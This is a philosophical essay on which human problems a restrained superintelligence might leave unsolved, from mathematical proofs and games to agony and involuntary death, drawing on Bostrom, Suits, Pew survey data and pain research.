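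The Riemann proof is not readable. Alpöge estimates that a written version would run past 250,000 pages, and no human has read the code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao told reporters that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from the proof, and compared the method to strip-mining. James Maynard, also a Fields medallist, is more hopeful. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that he thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. In a letter reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admits to losing "a principal guiding light"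 but expects others to simplify the argument massively.

A superintelligence could presumably write a clear proof, so this complaint would not apply to it, but it would still spoil the problem. Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0* that most problems at the frontier are still unsolved and that the supply of problems is infinite. That is some consolation for as long as AI can't solve the rest. In October Tao thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050, and Alpöge announced one the following month. Once an AI can answer any question a mathematician can pose, questions will stay open only if it holds back.

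A restrained superintelligence could wait until somebody asks before it solves an intellectual problem. Part of the anger in October was about how the work came to be done. Jagran Josh's *'Annihilated My Research Area'* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called for a boycott of OpenAI and said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". But people outside a field might ask for a solution too. Nautilus gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Patients once had to lie still in the machine for half an hour or more, which was almost impossible for children without sedation. A hospital engineer has a good claim to a theorem like that, but publishing it for her would spoil the problem for everyone else who wanted to solve it.

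Sometimes a superintelligence could tell a mathematician that a result is safe to use without revealing the proof. With the Riemann hypothesis, this would have spoiled little for mathematicians, because almost nobody thought it was false, and Pagel considers its truth almost the least interesting part of the news. For an open question that experts disagree about, the answer alone would spoil much more.

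### Turning a problem into a game

If an AI published every proof, people might still do mathematics, just as they still play chess knowing that a machine plays better. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His longer definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. A golfer's goal, getting a ball into a hole, can be described without mentioning golf. She uses only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. She accepts the rules because they make golf possible. A mathematician who refuses to look up a published proof fits this definition well.

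Games matter a great deal in the future that Bostrom (2024) imagines in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well, leading to a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work and people need a good culture of leisure. In deep redundancy, even the things people do for their own benefit lose their point. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because nanobots could condition their bodies while they slept and an AI could edit new skills into their brains.

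Part of Bostrom's answer is "artificial purpose", meaning tasks and challenges that AI designs to engage people's abilities. People can also agree not to use the help they have. Scott Alexander illustrates this with Everest in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Climbers can already hire a helicopter to the summit, but everyone knows this is cheating, so helicopters don't spoil the climb. A rule against teleporting to the top would work the same way.

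Such rules preserve everything that Bradford requires of an achievement, because the climb stays difficult and the climber still reaches the top by her own efforts. They don't preserve the stakes, meaning what is really lost if a problem goes unsolved, because no rule of a game can make anyone need the solution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

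Bostrom suggests some ways to restore stakes. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climb would make a real difference to someone. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. The trouble may be that the sadness exists only so that someone can relieve it. He thinks a sporting competition that a community cares about is a more natural version. The caring there is real, though the players still do not provide anything the spectators would otherwise lack.

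Bostrom also mentions zones in which the machines give no help, so a climber who falls into a crevasse dies. Alexander likes this idea best, but he asks what should happen if she lies there shouting that she regrets her choice. If the machines would rescue her, the danger was never real, but if they wouldn't, a superintelligence with good aims lets someone die while she begs for help. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, which leaves the question of whether anyone should be allowed to enter without one.

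A game can therefore restore what the player herself stands to lose, because she can bet her money or risk her life, but not what other people stood to lose. A simulated search for a cancer cure has the same limit. So a game is a close substitute for proving a theorem that no one needed, but a poor one for medical research.

How much this matters depends on what gives a life meaning. According to Hammerton, Bostrom admits that his utopia would fail the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's test, which says that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom answers that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never defends this view systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how to weigh a loss of meaning against the intense pleasures he expects utopia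 to offer.

Suits himself doubted that games would be enough for everyone. His hero, the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, defends a Utopia where machines do all the work and people play games. Scientific research there becomes a kind of puzzle-solving, since the computers already hold the answers. But at the end of the book the Grasshopper foresees that many people would think a life of games not worth living. They would persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. They would be doing the same things as before but enjoying them less once they knew they were playing a game, which suggests that they had partly enjoyed having something at stake.

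### Creative problems

A creative problem rarely has a single solution, so an AI can't spoil it for people the way it can spoil a theorem by proving it first. If a superintelligence writes a superb novel about a whaling voyage, a novelist can still write her own, and it will be a different book. But she might lose her readers, because machines could produce excellent novels faster than anyone could read them. Juhász remarks that people can value a human proof as they value handcrafted products. This applies more easily to novels, since many readers already care who wrote a book and what the author went through.

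The Fields medallists' declaration extends its argument to the creative professions. It holds that in many fields, years of training have served to develop understanding and the ability to form new ideas, as well as to produce a finished product. An art student who asks an AI for every sketch won't learn to draw. Unlike the established novelist, she is harmed by help she asked for, and the harm may take years to show.

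Suits raises a different worry about art through his Grasshopper, who argues that artists draw on people's hopes, failures and griefs and would have no subject in Utopia. Someone could take this as a reason to leave many personal problems unsolved. The argument has some force for ordinary disappointments but none for agony or starvation, because nobody should have to endure those to give novelists material.

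Some creative problems have stakes as serious as those in medicine. A designer may take pride in making a medicine label that people with poor eyesight can read, but until she gets it right, some of them will take the wrong dose. A superintelligence that could design the label should do so. It should also heal a tendon injury that stops a pianist from practising, because even if overcoming the injury might make a good story, she would not want to keep it.

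### Personal problems

With personal problems, part of the result is often that the person reached it themselves. An AI could make two estranged brothers pleasant to each other by adjusting their moods, but neither would have forgiven the other. Alexander raises a similar problem for religion, asking how people could confess and atone if technology could delete their sinfulness. Bostrom counts religious practice among the few purposes that would survive in his utopia, because no robot can fast on somebody's behalf. Likewise, only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her.

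A superintelligence could not solve problems of this sort outright, even if it wanted to. To reconcile two brothers who have quarreled, it could change them, remove the cause of the quarrel, or tell each what the other is too proud to admit. The last option would still leave the brothers to forgive each other.

Severe depression is a personal problem that a restrained superintelligence should solve outright. Leaving a problem to someone assumes that she is able to work on it, and depression can take that ability away. A climber who refuses a helicopter is still able to climb, but a severely depressed woman may hardly be able to get out of bed. Bradford's account also supports a cure, since it holds that achievement is valuable partly as an exercise of the will, and severe depression leaves very little will to exercise. Curing the depression would make her able to deal with the other problems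 in her life.

If a woman became depressed in a cruel marriage, a treatment that simply made her cheerful could leave her content to stay in it. A superintelligence would have to end the illness without dulling her judgement of her husband. Preserving that kind of judgement becomes the main consideration with milder unhappiness, because a man who dreads going to work every Monday may need to notice the dread and change jobs.

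### Social problems

Alexander observes that many philosophers have considered politics the most human activity, perhaps even the highest, and that Bostrom barely discusses it. Alexander expects political questions to outlast material ones. Even a society with no shortages would have to decide whether to permit zones where nobody can call for rescue. A superintelligence might work out which rule best fitted the citizens' values and impose it. The citizens would then live under a good law, but they would have had no part in making it and no need to persuade one another.

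Slow progress on a social problem, unlike slow progress on a theorem, mostly harms people other than those trying to solve it. Duminil-Copin bore most of the burden of his failed attempts himself. A politician may find the purpose of her life in reforming housing, but homeless people suffer for every year the reform takes. So the case for leaving a social problem to people is strongest when they disagree about how to live together and nobody suffers badly in the meantime, as when a town argues about what to build on an empty site.

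Famine is a clear case of a problem that a restrained superintelligence should solve outright, because people suffer and die for as long as it continues. Ending it would also leave most political questions open. People who all have enough to eat can still argue over who should own their country's farmland and how much to tax it.

"No one would want it kept" is true of famine only if we exclude people who would use hunger as a weapon. The economist Robin Hanson complains on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom builds his utopia on the values of present-day academics in rich Western countries and says little about honour or about enjoying the lamentations of the conquered. People in some past societies would have missed war, and besieging armies have used hunger deliberately. Their wish to keep these things carries little weight, because the conquered never agreed to take part. But Hanson's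 criticism is stronger for less terrible social problems, since academics may think they would miss public debate while plenty of other people would be relieved to stop attending meetings.

### What Americans want from AI now

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 people in its American Trends Panel between 9 and 15 June 2025, mostly online and sometimes by telephone. It asked them whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities.

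Majorities of Americans favoured giving AI at least a small role in practical and analytical work. In Pew's report, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues found that 74% supported this for forecasting the weather, 70% each for searching for financial crimes and for fraud in government benefits claims, and 66% for developing new medicines. But 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, according to Pew Research Center. KnowTechie's *Americans want AI out of their dating life and religion* reports that two-thirds wanted it to have no role in matchmaking, while 18% would accept some role, including 3% who would accept a big one.

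Pew also asked how AI will affect people's abilities. In HispanicAd's reprint of the findings, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected an improvement. Among young adults, 58% said AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40% of those aged 65 and over.

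These answers resemble the division between medical research, which people want solved, and faith and love, which they want to keep, but they are weak evidence for restraint by a superintelligence. A woman who wants no AI in matchmaking may think that it would choose badly, that the company behind it would sell her secrets, or that she should find a husband herself. Only the last reason would still apply to a wise and trustworthy AI, and the figures don't show how many people hold it. Distrust probably accounts for some of the answers, since a majority also said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

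Playing a role in solving a problem is also different from solving it outright. Someone who accepts a small role for AI in developing medicines hasn't said whether it should replace the researchers, and an AI could play a role in matchmaking by introducing two people and leaving the rest to them. It would be better to ask respondents which problems they would hand over entirely to an AI that never made mistakes and had no owner to please. Even then they would be guessing, because none of them has lived with such an AI.

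Mathematicians have already lost some problems to AI, so their testimony is better evidence of what that is like than a poll would be. But they were reacting to OpenAI, a company with products to sell, which had given them no warning. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that it had not disclosed how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Those who collected the reactions called them a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". They began collecting two days after the release, too soon for anyone to know whether new questions would replace the old ones.

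## Agony

Agony is suffering so intense that the person would give up almost anything to make it stop. It is the strongest candidate for solving outright because few people could list ways they had benefited from a severe burn, as Duminil-Copin could for an unsolved problem. A superintelligence holds back so that people can use their own effort and judgement, and someone in agony can hardly use either on anything except the pain.

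*Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes a family of views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering, above all severe suffering. People who value happiness or achievement just as highly can also want agony to end, since it destroys happiness and achievement too. They may still disagree about where agony begins and how much else should be eliminated along with it.

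### Where agony begins

One approach defines agony by how bad the suffering feels. Mayerfeld (1999), a political theorist, describes suffering as an affliction of feeling and thinks that people can measure it and compare it between individuals, though never easily. Agony would then be suffering above a certain point on the scale. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, the philosopher Justin Klocksiem finds a sudden jump in badness between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". That line is too low to pick out agony, since even a stubbed toe is genuinely painful.

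*Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (Parra, 2024) cites a survey of 1,604 people with cluster headache, a disorder that causes attacks of severe pain behind one eye. On the 0 to 10 scale that doctors often use, they rated its pain at 9.7 on average, and 72% gave it a 10. Those who had also experienced other kinds of pain gave labour an average of 7.2, gunshot wounds 6.0 and migraine 5.4. These comparisons are informative because they come from people who had felt both cluster headache and the other pain, whereas someone whose worst experience is a migraine might well call it a 9.

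Another approach relies on the sufferers' own judgment. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* credits Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding with the view that suffering is unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it. They hold that a single instance of such suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering. A superintelligence could use their threshold without accepting that ranking, because it would seldom have to choose between helping one torture victim and helping a million people with sore throats.

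Dutch doctors already apply a judgement of this kind. They may end a patient's life on request only if the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement. *Unbearable suffering without prospect of improvement*, by the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which check these cases, says that patients differ in what they can bear, depending on stamina, personality and what lies ahead. The doctor must still be able to see the situation from the patient's point of view and find the suffering "palpable". The Dutch test covers more than agony, since a patient who feels little pain today may find the prospect of the next two years unbearable. It also depends on the patient being able to explain their suffering, which a newborn can't do.

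Other people can observe a loss of the ability to think or act more easily than they can observe pain itself. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories*, which researchers use to compare the suffering of animals, has four levels: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. The scale covers fear and anxiety as well as bodily pain. Disabling pain is continuous, prevents most enjoyment and keeps interrupting thought. Excruciating pain takes up all of the sufferer's attention. People will willingly tolerate it only for seconds, and would sacrifice even their lives to end it.

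Yves, a French patient whom Parra quotes, says that in an attack "you would give everything, including your head, your own life, to make it stop". He also says he keeps an "agitated lucidity" throughout. He is plainly in agony, but an observer who expected his mind to collapse might conclude that he wasn't. A superintelligence should therefore believe sufferers' own reports when it can get them, and otherwise rely on behaviour and lost function.

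### How much of it there is

The newest global figures come from *The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021*, which Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues published in *The Lancet Global Health* in March 2025. They estimate that almost 73.5 million people had serious health-related suffering in 2021, 74% more than in 1990. Population growth explains only half of the increase. About 80% of these people lived in low- and middle-income countries, and 63% survived the year.

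*Developing a screening tool for serious health-related suffering* (2022) defines suffering as serious when it cannot be relieved without professional help and interferes with a person's physical, social, spiritual or emotional life. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (Kwete, Bhadelia and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers count the people affected. They start from 21 groups of conditions that often create a need for palliative care, such as cancer, dementia and heart disease. They take the number of deaths and cases in each country from a global database, then apply multipliers developed with expert clinicians to estimate how many of those people suffer seriously.

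The estimate of how many people are affected is more reliable than the estimate of how many days they have symptoms. An earlier version of the method gave a total for 2015 of 61 million people and at least 6 billion days with symptoms. To estimate how long patients with each condition need palliative care, the researchers surveyed 18 specialists in poorer countries twice. About 15 replied the first time and 5 the second. They lacked the money to update the number of days for the newer estimates.

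Neither count measures agony. A man whose breathlessness a nurse can ease counts as having serious health-related suffering, even if the breathlessness never gets so bad that he would give up almost anything to end it. Both counts also leave out most people with cluster headache, because the definition of such suffering covers only conditions that threaten or shorten life.

Parra estimated how much time people spend at each level of cluster headache pain. He assumed that 53 in every 100,000 adults have the disorder in a given year, or about 3 million people worldwide. He then simulated 3,036 patients, using published figures for how often attacks come and how long they last, and scaled up the result. He estimates that patients together spend 46,200 years in pain of at least 7 out of 10 each year, including 13,600 years in pain of at least 9. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 therefore more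 than triples the amount of pain that a superintelligence would have to end.

These totals are rough. *The Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire* (Kamm, Straube and Ruscheweyh, 2025) puts the share of people who ever have the disorder at between 41.1 and 124 per 100,000. Parra is least confident about intensity, because patients remember their pain as worse than they rated it at the time. In one diary study of 500 attacks, the median rating was about 7, compared with 9.7 in the survey, so many attacks probably fall short of agony.

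Palliative care could already ease much of the suffering that Knaul and colleagues count, if opioids and trained staff reached the people who need them. Cluster headache has no reliable treatment. Among patients who had tried oxygen, one of the standard treatments, 54% found it very or completely effective. A superintelligence would need to solve the supply problem in palliative care and discover a reliable treatment for cluster headache.

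### Pain as a warning

Pain protects the body, as people born without it show. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, because of mutations in a gene called *SCN9A*. They could feel touch and tell warm from cold. But all of them had bitten their lips or tongues badly as small children, and most had suffered broken bones or bone infections. A boy related to some of them performed in the street, walking on hot coals and pushing knives through his arms. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

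Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a different mutation, has had a far safer life. Doctors noticed her condition in her sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after hand surgery. She also feels very little anxiety. But she didn't realise that one of her hips had worn out until she could barely walk, and she has said she would have liked a warning.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a warning system for patients whose leprosy had destroyed the feeling in their hands. His team made sensors that signalled when the pressure on a hand became dangerous, but patients ignored the signals. The team then tried electric shocks, but patients switched the device off whenever they wanted to finish a job. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt, and that the person receiving it mustn't be able to turn it off.

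Pain can lose most of its awfulness without disappearing. Patients on morphine often report that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them, and Stilwell and colleagues argue in *What is Pain-Related Suffering?* that a person can hurt without suffering. If Brand was right, a superintelligence should leave pain somewhat bothersome, or people would neglect their injuries. But that doesn't justify agony. A cluster headache doesn't warn the sufferer of anything he could avoid, and a woman who knows she has bone cancer learns nothing from another night of pain. Extreme pain is also an unreliable guide to action, since animals in excruciating pain may run into danger, even towards predators.

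### Abolishing suffering or capping it

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto published online in 1995, the British philosopher David Pearce proposes that humanity use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. People's moods would still go up and down, but always within the range of well-being. A cook who touched a hot pan would feel a sharp drop from a very high level, which would prompt her to move her hand. Pearce expects to achieve this largely through genetic changes, and points out that some people already stay cheerful for most of their lives without losing their judgement.

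Brand's experience counts against this. His patients ignored warnings that didn't hurt, and Pearce's cook would have only a fall in pleasure to warn her. Pearce can reply that people already work hard to keep the pleasures they have, and that technology could handle the emergencies. Jo Cameron's life gives him some support, but she is one person, and other people had to discover some of her injuries.

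A more serious objection for a restrained superintelligence concerns grief and other feelings that respond to events. A widow whose worst day was slightly less wonderful than her best might act exactly as widows do now, and some people would still think she had failed to take in her husband's death. Pearce denies that love requires misery. But people who disagree with him endorse their reason for keeping grief, and abolishing suffering for everyone would override it. A change made before birth would also affect people who never agreed to it, although nobody agreed to their current genes either.

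A narrower proposal would cap suffering. People would still feel pain, fear and despair as they do today, but never so intensely that they would give up almost anything for relief. A sprained ankle would still make a hiker sit down, and failing an exam would still hurt. A cap leaves more to individual judgement, because adults who wanted Pearce's version could choose it for themselves.

Pearce's supporters have a good objection to a cap on the intensity of pain. A man could spend thirty years just below the cap, in pain that disrupted his every thought, and the superintelligence would consider its work done. The cap therefore needs to be combined with a limit on duration, or with ordinary treatment for all pain below it. The cap also has to be set at an exact point, and a later section discusses whether every such line is arbitrary.

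### Ordeals that people choose

An ultramarathon runner may be in severe pain at mile 90, but she can end most of it by sitting down. If she keeps going, there is evidently something she won't give up for relief. By the definition used here, she is not in agony, and a superintelligence has no reason to interfere. Much the same applies to a pilgrim who climbs to a shrine on his knees or a monk who fasts. It would be different if a coach or an abbot were forcing them to continue.

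Some chosen ordeals continue after the person wants them to stop. Among the Sateré-Mawé of the Brazilian Amazon, boys prove their manhood by wearing gloves woven with live bullet ants, whose stings hurt for many hours, even after the gloves come off. The boys are young, and their community expects them to go through with it. A superintelligence could allow the ceremony but offer each boy immediate relief whenever he asked for it. Some elders would object that an ordeal with an escape proves less, but arguably it proves more when a boy endures pain he could have stopped.

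Childbirth is harder to classify because a woman in labour can't stop. Many women refuse pain relief because they fear that it will slow the birth, harm the baby or leave them unable to move. A superintelligence could offer relief with none of these effects, which would remove their reason for refusing. Others want to feel the birth. The average rating of 7.2 for labour suggests that many could do so without reaching agony, though some women rated it a 10. A woman's earlier decision shouldn't bind her during labour, so she has to be able to change her mind at any moment.

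As with the consent test, being able to stop matters most in these cases. So for people who can ask, solving agony outright can mean guaranteeing relief the instant they want it.

### Those who cannot ask

Babies can't ask for pain relief, so offering it only on request would not help them. In the 1980s, surgeons still operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. Some definitions of suffering would allow babies' pain to be overlooked again. The physician Eric Cassell defined suffering as distress at a threat to one's integrity as a person. Stilwell and colleagues point out that if such distress requires self-reflection, the definition excludes infants, animals and people with impaired cognition.

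Even the sufferer's willingness to give things up can fail as a test of agony. McMahan (2021), a moral philosopher, imagines individuals who can feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, hopes or fears. They would never want their pain to stop, so the definition, read strictly, implies they could not be in agony. This seems wrong if their pain feels the way Yves's does. A superintelligence should give relief by default to those who can't ask for it, and treat screaming, shaking and rigid muscles as evidence that they need it.

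Researchers can only infer what an animal feels, and Welfare Footprint has tried to put numbers on those inferences. In many slaughterhouses, electrified water stuns chickens before machines cut their throats. The group estimates that an average bird spends about one second in excruciating pain where the current stuns effectively, and 70 seconds where operators set it to limit damage to the carcass. In a plant that kills 100,000 birds a day, that adds up to 28 hours of excruciating pain per working day in the first case and 81 days in the second. The estimates are midpoints of wide ranges and depend on inference, but they show that changing the settings could prevent a great deal of agony without new science.

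Wild animals make the task far larger. Ecologists estimate that there are about 50 billion wild birds, against roughly 8 billion people, and about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a year, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring live to breed. Nobody knows whether ants or newly hatched fish can feel anything, let alone agony. If they can feel agony, human agony is a tiny part of the total. A superintelligence would have to find out whether they can before it could know the size of the task.

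Ending agony in the wild would also require changing whole ecosystems. A cure for cluster headache leaves the rest of a patient's life as it was, but wild animals starve, fall ill and are eaten because of how ecosystems work. Pearce accepts that ecosystems would have to change, and would control animals' numbers with contraception and eventually alter predators or let them die out. Capping the intensity of animals' suffering would be less drastic. A gazelle would still fear lions and run from them, but it would not feel the worst of being eaten alive. Somebody would still have to alter every species that can suffer, or watch over every animal.

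The usual arguments for restraint hardly apply to predation, since a gazelle achieves nothing by being eaten and has not chosen to be hunted. A better argument is that a mistake could spread through a food web and cause more suffering than it prevented, which is a reason for the superintelligence to go slowly while it is still learning. People may also value wilderness that nobody manages, but that is a weaker reason for restraint, because the animals suffer for it and few people would accept it as grounds for leaving a lost child in the forest.

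### Too high or too low

If a superintelligence set the threshold too low, runners' legs would stop burning, and injuries would go untreated because they no longer hurt enough. People would complain, and some would ask for their old sensations back.

If a superintelligence set its threshold for relieving pain too high, people would beg for help and not get it. *Non-Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical guideline, reports that the pain drives 55% of patients to consider suicide. But those who suffer most from a high threshold may be the least able to complain. Babies can't explain what is wrong, and many prey animals hide signs of pain. Because a threshold that is too high may draw no complaints, unlike one that is too low, a superintelligence should set the threshold lower for those who can't speak.

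Medicine now both undertreats and overtreats pain. *Towards opioid access without excess* describes more than 50 million people in poorer countries who suffer for lack of pain relief, and an estimated 39.5 million people worldwide with opioid use disorder. The second figure is an imperfect measure of overtreatment, because addiction comes from the drug, not from treating pain that was too mild. A superintelligence that could relieve pain without causing addiction would have less reason to limit treatment.

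### A patient who refuses relief

Suppose a woman of seventy is dying of bone cancer and refuses morphine. A superintelligence should first find out why. If she wants a clear head while her children visit, it can ease the pain without making her drowsy, and she will probably accept. The Dutch committees likewise consider a treatment's burden on the patient when they judge whether it is a realistic option. If her husband thinks painkillers are for the weak, the superintelligence can make sure she decides for herself.

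But she says she wants the pain. She is a Catholic who believes her suffering unites her with Christ, and she has thought about it for years. The superintelligence may think her religion is false, but acting on that would replace her wishes with ones she wouldn't recognise. Yudkowsky's rule that human helpers should accept an informed refusal fits her case. By day she is in great pain but can pray through it, so she is not yet in agony.

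Suppose a woman's pain gets worse at night and she screams for it to stop, but the next morning she is calm and glad that nobody listened. Her reasons for accepting the pain depend on offering it up in prayer, which she can't do when it is at its worst. If the superintelligence relieves her wrongly, that is also a smaller error than wrongly leaving her in pain, because she can return to her pain in the morning, but nobody can undo a night of agony.

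She might answer that Christ too felt abandoned, and instruct the superintelligence beforehand to ignore her screams. That instruction is close to a contract to become a slave, because it would leave her no way out when she most wanted one. The superintelligence should tell her in advance that it won't agree.

When she screamed, the superintelligence could reduce the pain for a minute, until she was able to think, and ask whether she wanted it back. No doctor can do this. If she said no, or couldn't answer, it would keep the pain down until morning. If she clearly said yes, night after night, it would have little justification left for overruling her, provided that a word from her would stop the pain again.

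## Involuntary death

Even with her pain relieved, the woman with bone cancer would still die of it. A superintelligence could presumably cure the cancer, and then whatever would have killed her next. It could even change the rule that people age and die, which was Yudkowsky's example of a background rule to replace. He calls it "the diametric opposite" of what he would prefer.

Proposals to change this rule usually do not aim to end all death. Soares, for example, hopes for an end to senseless death. Involuntary death is death that the person did not choose and would not choose on reflection, so the term excludes the deaths of people who have good reasons to die, such as the Dutch patients whose doctors end their lives on request. Some deaths meet only one half of this definition. A man who tries to kill himself on the night his wife leaves has chosen to die, but he would probably not choose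 it a month later. A woman in a coma may have wanted to die without ever telling anyone.

### From curing diseases to making people unkillable

A superintelligence that only cured diseases one at a time would extend lives less than people might expect. In rich countries an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so an 85-year-old who survives one illness soon gets another. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Most people would still grow frail and die at about the age they expect to. Patients could still refuse any cure.

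A treatment for ageing would change much more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates the effect from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If everyone kept that rate for life, they could expect to live about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Most remaining deaths would come from external causes such as accidents. If the treatment is optional, each person decides whether to start it and when to stop.

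A superintelligence could also prevent accidents, for example with cars that can't hit a child or ground that softens under a falling climber. The child loses nothing by this, but the climber may have accepted the danger, so she would need a way to decline the protection in advance. Bostrom mentions a more radical option, in which people store copies of their minds and doctors use the copies to restore them after a fatal accident. Philosophers disagree about whether the restored person would be the same person who died.

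If a superintelligence made everyone impossible to kill, people could no longer choose whether to die. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) asks whether readers would drink an irreversible elixir of life if suicide were also impossible. Readers can refuse the elixir, but nobody could refuse a change the superintelligence made to everyone, or undo it if they later regretted it.

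### Would an endless life become tedious?

The best-known argument for staying mortal comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 paper "The Makropulos Case". He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gives her an elixir when she is 42. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would immortality be desirable* (2012), a dose keeps her at the same biological age for 300 years, after which she must take another or die. By then she is bored and cold, and she lets herself die.

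Williams thought that death is usually bad for the person who dies, because it frustrates desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up. He called these categorical desires, and distinguished them from desires that people have only on the assumption that they will be alive, like wanting a comfortable bed.

Williams argued, though, that nobody's categorical desires could last forever. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a woman like her and matter to her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing and she finds new interests, it is unclear why the present Elina should look forward to the life of a woman whose aims she doesn't share. He concluded that an endless life would become intolerable and that people are lucky to have the chance to die.

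The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that people can enjoy some pleasures, such as music, good food or prayer, again and again if they leave enough time in between. People's characters also change gradually in ordinary life. Few adults have the aims they had at seven, yet people still think children have reason to look forward to growing up. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, likewise concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) contends that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, which is plausible, because no one has lived for even 130 years.

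Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, on which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a strong reason to refuse the New Statesman's elixir but a much weaker reason to refuse Elina's, because she can try 300 years and stop if they go badly. Williams's argument therefore supports a right to stop, but not making people die at eighty, when on his own view most of them would still have reasons to live.

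A right to stop living is not quite the same as growing old. A woman who dies of old age doesn't have to choose the day, and none of her children will ask why she wanted to leave them. If nobody aged, she would have to end her life on purpose, and she might put it off for decades because her family begged her to stay. An anti-ageing treatment that people must keep renewing would help her more than ending ageing for everyone, because she could let it lapse and die as her grandparents did. Children would need a different arrangement, in which a superintelligence could keep them healthy until they were old enough to decide, since a young adult can still choose to start ageing.

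### A machine that won't let anyone die

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel written in 1994, Roger Williams imagines what happens without a right to stop. A programmer called Lawrence builds a superintelligence that cannot, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm, without realising how much harm it will be able to perceive. It saves Caroline, a dying old woman, and makes her immortal. She can have whatever she asks for, but she no longer sees any point in her life. She becomes famous for staging her own violent deaths, which the machine always reverses.

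The rule comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must put preventing harm ahead of obeying people. Because the machine counts every death as harm, nobody can order it to let someone die. Yudkowsky cites the novel and *With Folded Hands* as examples of what a designer might produce by solving the technical problems of AI without thinking carefully about its aims. He thought most careless designers would fail to solve those problems and would kill everyone.

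Rescuing Caroline was defensible. The machine found a dying woman who might have wanted to live, and it could ask her properly only once she was well. It went wrong afterwards, when she could speak for herself and her answer made no difference. A superintelligence should likewise wake the woman in a coma and ask whether she wants to live, because even an excellent guess about her answer is a poor reason to let her die when she could give it herself.

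### The dragon and the risky operation

Bostrom (2005) argues against accepting death through a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*. A giant dragon demands thousands of human victims every day. People fight it and fail. As 33rd Square's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2013) recounts, they come to believe that it is invincible and find justifications for it. Some say that the dragon is part of the natural order, or that being eaten gives life its meaning. The king spends heavily on transporting the victims and looking after their families. Eventually engineers work out how to build a missile that can pierce the dragon's scales. A young man whose father is on the last train begs the king to stop it, but the train goes ahead. After the missile kills the dragon, the king says that they could have killed it years earlier, and he asks the young man to forgive him.

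The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing, and his main point is that people who can't escape an evil are inclined to make excuses for it. That is a reason to distrust much of the praise for mortality, though it doesn't refute any particular argument. Williams, for one, did not make excuses for the deaths of people who wanted to live. The fable is only about involuntary death, since nobody in it wants to go to the dragon and shooting the dragon wouldn't stop anyone from dying by choice. Bostrom also says he wants more healthy years, since extra years of sickness would be pointless.

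Bostrom's 2026 paper asks how soon people should build a superintelligence, given that they are already dying. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom says they consider this far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death. He responds that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

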